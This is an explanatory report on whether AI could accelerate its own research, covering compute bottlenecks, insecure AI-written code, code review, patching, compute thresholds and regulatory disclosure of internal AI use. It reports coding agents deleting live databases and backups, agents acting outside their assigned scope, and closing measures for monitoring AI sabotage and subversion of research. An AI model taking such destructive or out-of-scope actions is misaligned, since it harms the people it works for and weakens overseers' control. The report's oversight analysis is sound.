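A major weakness of the estimates is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. Because the numbers of researchers and chips rose together, a statistical analysis can easily overstate how much of the progress came from researchers rather than chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high.

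The value of λ in their example, 1.40, is another reason for suspicion, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Most economists would expect less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some tasks have to wait for others. Growing computing power may partly explain the high value. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, tenfold speed would take about 23 months instead of 17.

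Some errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates of r ignore post-training and better tools, so they miss part of what researchers achieved. A more capable AI researcher may also be worth more than the model assumes, since many mediocre scientists can't always replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published in a field, and that count could be too high or too low.

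On balance, this evidence slightly favours r above 1, if computing power for experiments isn't a constraint. Most of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds.

### Why experiments might hold research back

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would have many more ideas but no more capacity to test them. This is the main objection to the argument that AI could keep speeding up its own development through software alone. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) is one of the main statements of that argument.

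The strength of the objection depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers choose their experiments better. They are complements if each needs the other, like bakers and ovens. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker may help, but a tenth would spend most of the time waiting to use it.

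Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). With equal weights on computing power for research (K) and labour (L), their equation is

research output = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation becomes

research output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If K stays at 1 while L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2. Unlimited labour with fixed computing power can therefore at most double research output. The next table shows how much this result depends on the elasticity.

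| Research labour, with computing power fixed at 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, the condition for an intelligence explosion is the same as before, r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, the λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example would in effect be 0.70, the slowing case in the earlier table.

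If σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an intelligence explosion by themselves.

If the elasticity (σ) is below 1, output has a limit, but that limit can be far away. With equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a dangerous amount of it. Estimates of σ have to be fairly precise to be useful, and the available ones are far from precise.

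### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that would suggest computing can substitute for people.

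In the baseline analysis, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Taken at face value, this estimate means that a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

Their other analysis assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. Such experiments have become more expensive as training runs have grown, even though each calculation costs less. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would produce no extra progress.

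Neither result is reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for each company's research computing power. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong, because it in effect treats the number of such experiments as constant.

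The baseline has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed its result from strong substitutes to near-perfect complements. That should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly. The data in both analyses also end before AI did much of the work. They show how companies responded when they could hire more people, but an AI workforce could grow a hundredfold or more without any hiring.

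### Ways to get by with fewer experiments

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, finds unconvincing the objection that a shortage of computing power would limit this speedup. Chan and colleagues list several ways around such a shortage: learning more from small experiments, using less computing power for each experiment, switching to methods that need less of it, and finding improvements that need no experiments.

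Learning more from small experiments is the most promising way to sustain progress without new chips. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test one thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Developers already make such predictions. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size, even a very large one, doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at prediction, so that useful experiments kept shrinking as the research workforce grew.

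More efficient training methods may not let a company run more experiments. They reduce the compute needed for each experiment, but they reduce the compute needed for the main training run by the same proportion. The company will probably use the saving to train a better model, and then has to test new ideas on something close to that model. If experiments have to keep up with the best models, the company can run only as many as before.

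Some improvements, such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini, need little computing. But the kernel saved only 1% of training time, and there must be some limit to how much developers can save by speeding up existing calculations. Bigger advances have usually changed what the model learns or how it learns.

*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that the transformer brings large gains only in big training runs. This is the most serious evidence against relying on small experiments. Researchers who tested the transformer only at a small scale might have thought it a modest improvement and moved on. If the next important idea is similar, AI researchers without large experiments could overlook it, however many of them there are.

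The finding also implies that r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than historical estimates suggest. Some of the progress attributed to better software happened only because companies could afford larger training runs, and without more chips they couldn't use new ideas that work only at a still larger scale. But companies already have very large clusters, so they could still use any idea that works at today's scale.

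A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. Models can make their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, since an agent can change a training method and test whether the result improves. Biology is harder because the answers often have to come from a laboratory.

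Any work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up research, as Amdahl's law describes. If such work took a tenth of the research time, research could never go more than ten times as fast. There are no good data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

### The time between one model and the next

In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. That is far shorter than what Ord calls the generation time, which is three months or more when each round needs a newly trained model. Until the new model is ready, the old one must keep doing the research.

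Long training runs slow the loop, but they don't set a fixed limit on progress, because each new model can be a bigger advance than the last. Suppose AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model replaces the old one, and everything else in Chan and colleagues' example stays the same. The nine doublings then take about 25 months instead of 17. By the end, progress is about four and a half times as fast as at the start, compared with more than ten times in the original example.

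The acceleration still happens in this version, so training time is a weaker objection than a shortage of experiments. Training time delays the acceleration, which gives people more time to respond. If each round takes three months, the first year brings four new models and a little under three doublings, which is about today's pace. Most of the acceleration comes in the second year.

Developers can shorten the rounds with post-training or more efficient training. But Ord's doubt about scaffolds also applies to post-training. The quick gains may run out, and the developer then has to wait for a full training run.

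## What goes wrong when AI-written code is deployed, and what catches it?

AI-written code can do harm even if it never speeds up AI research. A security hole in a hospital's booking system puts patients' records at risk whoever wrote it. Programmers now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. In a demanding test from October 2026, the best coding agent produced code that worked and avoided a known security flaw on only a quarter of the tasks. AI compares better with human programmers than that figure suggests, so the growing amount of code is a bigger worry than the quality of each line. AI also helps defenders, and it now finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

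### How often AI-written code is insecure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. People easily miss these flaws because the program otherwise works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to rebuild the part of a program that imports uploaded files. Its version passed all 14 tests of whether the import worked but failed all four security tests because it read the files with a tool that follows instructions hidden inside them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same tool.

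The benchmark starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the researchers removed the flawed code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, giving 450 tasks. Each agent received a description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

The six agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of tasks, but their code was both working and secure on only 16% to 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code on 89% of tasks and code that was also secure on 25%, so about 72% of its working solutions were insecure.

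These figures don't measure how much everyday code is insecure. The researchers favoured large projects and complicated repairs, and every task comes from a place where the original developers had left a vulnerability, so the original code would score zero. The benchmark does show that leading agents often repeat such mistakes when nobody mentions security.

Scores improved when the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 25% to 46%, two of the other three models they retested gained about 16 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. Even with the added sentence, every model's code was still insecure on most tasks.

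Success also varied with the kind of flaw. Without the reminder, agents produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts on tasks involving memory errors, such as writing past the end of a storage area, but in under 1% on tasks where the program had to withhold private information. A programmer can prevent most memory errors by writing each piece of code carefully, but deciding what to withhold means thinking about who will use the program and what they should be allowed to see, and the task descriptions didn't cover that.

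An earlier test, *Broken by Default* (2026), gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the code samples they wrote. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced vulnerable code 48% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o, 62%. All seven models are now old. In 2021, researchers found flaws in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested in security-sensitive situations, but the tests differ too much to show a trend.

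### Comparison with human programmers

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares code written by people and by AI for the same tasks. The researchers collected 787,562 functions that people had written for public projects, and had three AI models each write a version of every function from its attached description. A static analyser, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, checked all the versions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding.

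| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

All three models did worse than people in Java, and two of them did clearly worse in Python. The shares in C were close, but human-written C code had 13,565 high-severity findings, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models.

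AI's advantage in C comes mostly from writing less code. The human functions averaged 26 lines and the AI versions 7 to 15. Human code had roughly 1.8 high-severity findings per thousand lines, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's model, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Shorter code is often better, but Improta and colleagues think the AI versions were short partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases.

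The three models are old as well. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third of them. But they had picked tasks that had already caused trouble, so that rate is weak evidence about ordinary work.

AI-written code compares better with human code in studies of real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people, made between December 2024 and July 2025. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Within 90 days of merging, projects had reversed 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from Devin, another agent, and 11.5% of those from people. The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. However, people may have given the agents easier jobs, and the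 results may not apply to newer agents.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's label. About 1.7% of them introduced a security issue. AI tools added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, but the study had no human group for comparison. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of its sample of AI-generated code from GitHub.

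All four of these studies searched for patterns, a method that misses many flaws. *Broken by Default* reports that six standard tools together missed 97.8% of the flaws that its own method had proved mathematically. The low percentages from real projects are therefore probably underestimates, for both human-written and AI-written code. Comparisons between the two are still useful if the tools miss flaws in both equally often, but nobody has established that they do.

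Confirmed cases are even rarer. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 74 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026, but they could count only cases where the tool had left some sign of its use.

### More code, and the same flaw in many places

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, so flaws per line would have to fall by about seven eighths to keep the number of new flaws level. If Claude's code is about as good as the engineers' own, and the extra code is as exposed to attack as the old code was, the company is adding flaws about eight times as fast, before any are caught in review or repaired.

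The one measurement across many companies is more encouraging. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, collected by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while their bug counts rose by only 9%. Bugs per merged change therefore fell by about 45%, even though the average change was more than twice as large. But these counts include only bugs that somebody has found, and security flaws can stay hidden for years.

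AI can also spread a flaw by copying it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the code from 20 places where real C and C++ projects had once had a vulnerability, then asked agents to write it again. Each agent did every task in two versions of the project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

Agents wrote secure code much less often when the similar code was insecure. The rate fell by an average of 35 percentage points across five models, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Twenty places is a small sample, but every model's rate fell by at least 25 points. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web program next to finished ones that they didn't need to use. When the finished programs were insecure, the share of new programs that were both working and secure fell by 3.4 points on average.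 It rose by 4.4 points when the finished programs were secure.

When the researchers asked the agents to explain their flawed code, the explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed another part of the project. When asked to review the same code for bugs, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Telling agents to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Each copied flaw also gives the next agent another bad example.

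The evidence that one model spreads the same flaw across unrelated projects is less direct. In the Python functions that Improta and colleagues studied, one pattern that can let an attacker run commands on the computer appeared 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in people's. A programmer with that habit would put it into perhaps a few dozen projects, while a popular model can repeat it in projects across its whole user base. Different models also share some weaknesses. For 252 of the 450 tasks in Wu and colleagues' test, none of the six models produced secure code.

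A shared coding habit is easier to find and correct than thousands of individual ones. Once defenders know the pattern, they can search for it everywhere. The developer can also train it out of the next model, but flawed code already in use remains until someone repairs it.

### Reviewers who can't keep up, and code nobody understands

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its staff to double their output. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, the queue grew, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the main version.

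*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports similar trouble at Meta. Over a year, the average code change roughly doubled in length and each developer made 51% more changes, so there was about three times as much code per developer to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

In public projects, much of the shortfall in review of AI-written code comes from a small group of contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source code for AI research, a second person reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use. The typical rate for changes with signs of AI use was eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the rate was below 30%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*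 (2026) also found that people review agents' changes less often than changes by other people, though the gap has been narrowing.

Code review also teaches a second person how the code works, but only if someone reads the change. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which only 26% of engineers and managers were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as they understood human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so had an interest in the result. *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026) describes another survey, funded by a company that sells debugging tools, which found that the main delays had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code.

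*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) doesn't have this sponsor problem and has a larger sample, with 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from one large software company. Reviewers there complained about code authors who didn't take responsibility for what their AI tools had written. An Anthropic employee describes the author's side, saying that on days when everything breaks, they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

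This route to harm has the weakest evidence, nearly all of which is people's own reports of how well they understand the code. The harm is probably slower repair, since somebody has to work out how the program behaves before fixing it. AI can also speed up repairs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude found the cause, an obscure debugging setting, in about two hours. The company says this work would normally take two or three days.

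### Agents with access to live systems

An agent that can repair a live system can usually damage it too. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent also deleted the backups.

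In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a less certain case in which an agent with access to a production server erased months of editing, and the backups reportedly failed too.

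Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Calculating a rate would also require a count of all the times agents worked safely on live systems.

People make this mistake too. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a site that stores programmers' projects, deleted the wrong database, and the company lost about six hours of data because several of its backup methods had stopped working. The agents' accidents differ mainly in speed. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so a company has to set limits beforehand, for example by denying the agent permission to delete data and keeping backups where it can't reach them. These limits matter for deliberate actions too, because agents have sometimes acted outside their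 assigned scope, as Chan and colleagues report.

### What AI catches

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so this is an improvement. But Anthropic hasn't said how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and too many would lead engineers to ignore it.

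Automated review that catches a third of serious bugs isn't enough to offset the growth in code. If engineers merge eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs, 5.3 times as many get through even after review removes a third. Review would have to catch seven eighths to keep the number from rising. The large survey in *Level Up!* is consistent with this, because people who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the number of changes.

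Using a different model as the reviewer should help. In Wu and colleagues' test of six models, the best model secured 25% of the tasks, but 44% were secured by at least one of the six. Yet 47% of the people in Kerner's survey said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. That is better than no review, since the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment recognised most of their own flaws when asked, and the models in *Broken by Default* recognised 78.7% of theirs. In both studies the researchers already knew the code was flawed, so neither result shows how well a reviewer would do on a mixture of good and bad code.

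AI can also look for flaws in programs that have been in use for years. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software, the Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 flaws that the company rates as high or critical severity. Most software in use predates coding agents, so people probably wrote most of the flawed code. These findings are the best evidence that AI could make the world's software safer overall, if someone fixes the flaws before attackers find them with similar models.

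A machine-checked proof can rule out some kinds of flaw for every input within stated limits, whereas a test tries only some of the possible inputs. Someone writes down exactly what the program must never do. An AI system then writes a step-by-step argument that the program never does it, and a separate, much simpler program checks each step. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a wrong step fails the check.

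Such proofs used to take too much expert labor for most software. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library before it could prove anything. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

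A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. In one of Anthropic's examples, which concerns a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows only that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, provided that they do one thing at a time. Proofs are most practical for memory errors, because the rule is the same for nearly every program, but agents already avoid these flaws more often than others. Protecting private information, which agents almost never did in Wu and colleagues' test, is harder to prove because someone must first decide what counts as private.

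### Why patching is now the slow step

Anthropic says Project Glasswing has moved the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to patching them. A patch is a small change that repairs a program already in use. The program's maintainers have to confirm that the reported flaw is real, write a repair, and check that it doesn't break anything else. If that took one working day per flaw, 10,000 flaws would take one person about 45 years. Then every organisation that uses the program has to test and install the new version, often at a time when its own systems can be offline.

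AI helps with writing patches, but less than it helps with finding flaws. *SecProbe* (2026) tested coding agents on 353 repair tasks. The best combination of model and tools, built on the Chinese model GLM 5.3, completed a full repair in 28% of runs. Many other runs made progress without finishing, which can be dangerous if the owner believes the flaw is fixed. Stronger models have come out since, so the rate is probably higher now. Even with better models, organisations will still have to install each repair.

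Rushing the installation is also risky. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. AP's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused the disruption to Microsoft 365.

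The NSA outage is the exception, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is one official's explanation of one outage, and doesn't justify blaming AI for the whole week. But it fits a problem that any organisation with a long list of urgent patches will have. Testing each patch properly takes time, and every delay gives attackers longer to exploit the flaw that the published repair reveals, as in the Firefox test.

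Flaws in AI-written code go into the same queue. Liu and colleagues tracked problems that AI tools had introduced, most of them minor, and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old. This suggests that the owners were not steadily working through the list, since a smaller share of the older problems would then have remained.

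### When going back to the old version works

The obvious objection is that if a new version of a program causes problems, its owner can restore the old one, which programmers call a rollback. In Kraishan's study, projects reversed 6% to 15% of changes. Rollback works well when people notice a fault at once and the fault has no lasting effects.

Rollback restores the program, but it can't undo what the program has already done.

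| What went wrong | What restoring the old version does |
|---|---|
| A website stops loading | Solves the problem, often within minutes |
| A program writes wrong amounts into customers' accounts | Stops new errors, but someone still has to find and correct the old ones |
| An agent deletes a database | Nothing, because only a backup can bring the data back |
| An attacker copies private records through a security hole | Closes the hole if the old version didn't have it, but the attacker keeps the records |
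| A security patch causes an outage | Ends the outage and reopens the hole |

The time before anyone notices also matters. A flaw does harm for as long as it takes to discover and then to withdraw:

time exposed = time to notice + time to withdraw

Being able to change software quickly shortens the time needed to withdraw a faulty change, but not the time needed to notice it. Liu and colleagues describe a bug that Devin introduced into Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, which the maintainer took 42 days to fix. If noticing a faulty change takes 42 days and withdrawing it takes one, then cutting the withdrawal to a minute reduces the exposure by about 2%. This bug made the program fail whenever anyone used one of its features, so users had a good chance of noticing it, but a security hole causes no such failure. In one of Microsoft's own public projects, GitHub Copilot added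 code that could have let an attacker tamper with a database, and the code stayed there for several weeks.

Some faults are found quickly. Within hours, a maintainer of ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, corrected careless error handling that Claude had written. Automated review and monitoring can make quick detection more common, and they would reduce harm more than faster rollback would.

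A fault in the code that trains an AI model is harder to undo. The developer can correct the code in minutes, but that doesn't change a model already trained with the faulty version. If the developer finds the fault at the end of a three-month training run, they can try to correct the model with post-training or start the run again. Developers usually save copies of a model as it trains, so they may have to repeat only the training that followed the fault, if they can tell when it began.

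## Are code and algorithms harder to monitor and restrict than chips?

Chips are easier to monitor and restrict than code. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and use as much electricity as a town, while an important improvement to an AI system may be a few lines of text that only one company has. But AI software has to run on chips, so a government that controls data centres has some control over the software too. The extent of that control depends on whether officials can learn what the chips are doing, and on how quickly better software reduces the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

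### Why governments can keep track of chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI through chips. One reason is that large groups of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. Officials can also count chips and look up how fast each one is.

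Chips are also easy to withhold. Anyone who uses one must own or rent it, and the owner can cut off a renter. Very few firms supply them. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore cover nearly every new AI chip.

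Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms "low" both for how easily outsiders can detect them and for how easily anyone can keep others from using them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an estimate that training had become as much as 20,000 times more efficient, with most of the gain coming from two changes. These were the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, which means spending the same training budget on a smaller model and more data. A company could make the second change by editing a few numbers in a settings file, and its data centre would look the same from outside.

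Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. AI companies now publish less about their methods, which slows their rivals but also keeps regulators from finding out what has changed.

Inside a company, though, software can be easier to monitor than physical work. Programmers' tools record who changed each line and when. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI agents leave detailed logs, and that a company can watch the agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. A regulator's difficulty is getting access to these records and then working out which of thousands of changes matter.

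### How better software weakens a compute threshold

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Regulators use training compute as a rough stand-in for ability because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it becomes less reliable each year as software improves.

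If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / g^t

In his Epoch AI article, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess that g is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If g is 10, the compute needed halves every 3.6 months.

Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute have some dangerous ability. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, it completes roughly 3 × 10^21 in 90 days. Training a model at the threshold in 90 days therefore takes about 32,000 chips. The table shows how many chips a later developer would need to train an equally able model in the same time.

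| Years after the rule | Compute needed falls 2-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 3,200 | 640 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 320 | 13 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 32 | Less than 1 |

With a 10-fold fall each year, the chips' electricity use drops from about 41 megawatts to 41 kilowatts in three years. A power company would know about the first cluster, but the second would fit in an ordinary office building. The government could leave a margin by starting with a threshold of 10^25, but at this rate that would gain only one year.

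The rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. Even at these slower rates, the reductions compound. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at 3-fold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

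At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a halving time of two months. MIRI measured how quickly developers can match an ability that another developer's model already has. That is the relevant rate for a threshold, because the models that stay below it are mostly followers. Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

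The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable, because some software gains are smaller in smaller training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 26 times as efficient as an older design at 3 × 10^16 operations, but only 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15. But if AI doubled the pace of software progress, the number of chips needed would fall 100-fold each year instead of 10-fold, and the developer would need only 32 chips after 18 months instead of three years.

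A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. A fixed threshold can therefore burden dozens of ordinary models while missing some that have the ability it was meant to control.

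A training-compute threshold still covers new leading models, because companies have increased the training compute of their best models about 5-fold a year. Sastry and colleagues therefore think the threshold's usefulness depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a certain level of ability. A military advantage comes mostly from being ahead. But a model that can help make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when better models appear, though society may have better defences by then.

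### What developers must disclose about internal use

The companies most likely to speed up AI research are already above today's thresholds, so reporting requirements matter more for them than where the thresholds are set. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as of January 2026. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover internal use to some extent.

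| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risks from internal use | Must cover catastrophic risks from internal use | Must cover risks throughout the model's life |
| Routine reports to officials | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | Detailed report when the model goes on the market |
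| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the company never releases the model |

Both state laws cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects some safety staff who report concerns. New York has no such protection, but it requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know which companies to monitor.

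Kwon and Casper found that the rules give companies a lot of discretion. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model can go from a few experiments to daily use by the whole research staff without anyone making a decision that clearly requires a review.

The timing of the reports is another weakness. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February, adding training and tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it need not disclose any of them separately. New tools can take effect within days and post-training within weeks, so a developer could improve a system several times between quarterly summaries.

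Officials also have few ways to check what they receive. The state laws require summaries but not the test results behind them. For a model that never goes on sale, European officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process. A US federal bill from 2025 would have let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have needed to know that a secret system existed. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

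Current reporting rules would not reliably reveal that AI had taken over a company's research. According to Chan and colleagues' article on the intelligence explosion, these rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which figures companies should report.

### What companies could measure instead

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, which fall roughly into three groups.

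| Question | Measures |
|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Test scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending |
| How fast is AI improving? | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
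| Are people still in control? | How much deliberate sabotage monitoring catches in tests; tests for misaligned behaviour; AI's part in major decisions; faults found in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research; what AI may do without approval |

The last group of measures addresses what they call the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They recommend reading the measures together. If AI took part in more major decisions while people found more faults in its work, that would be a much clearer warning than either change alone.

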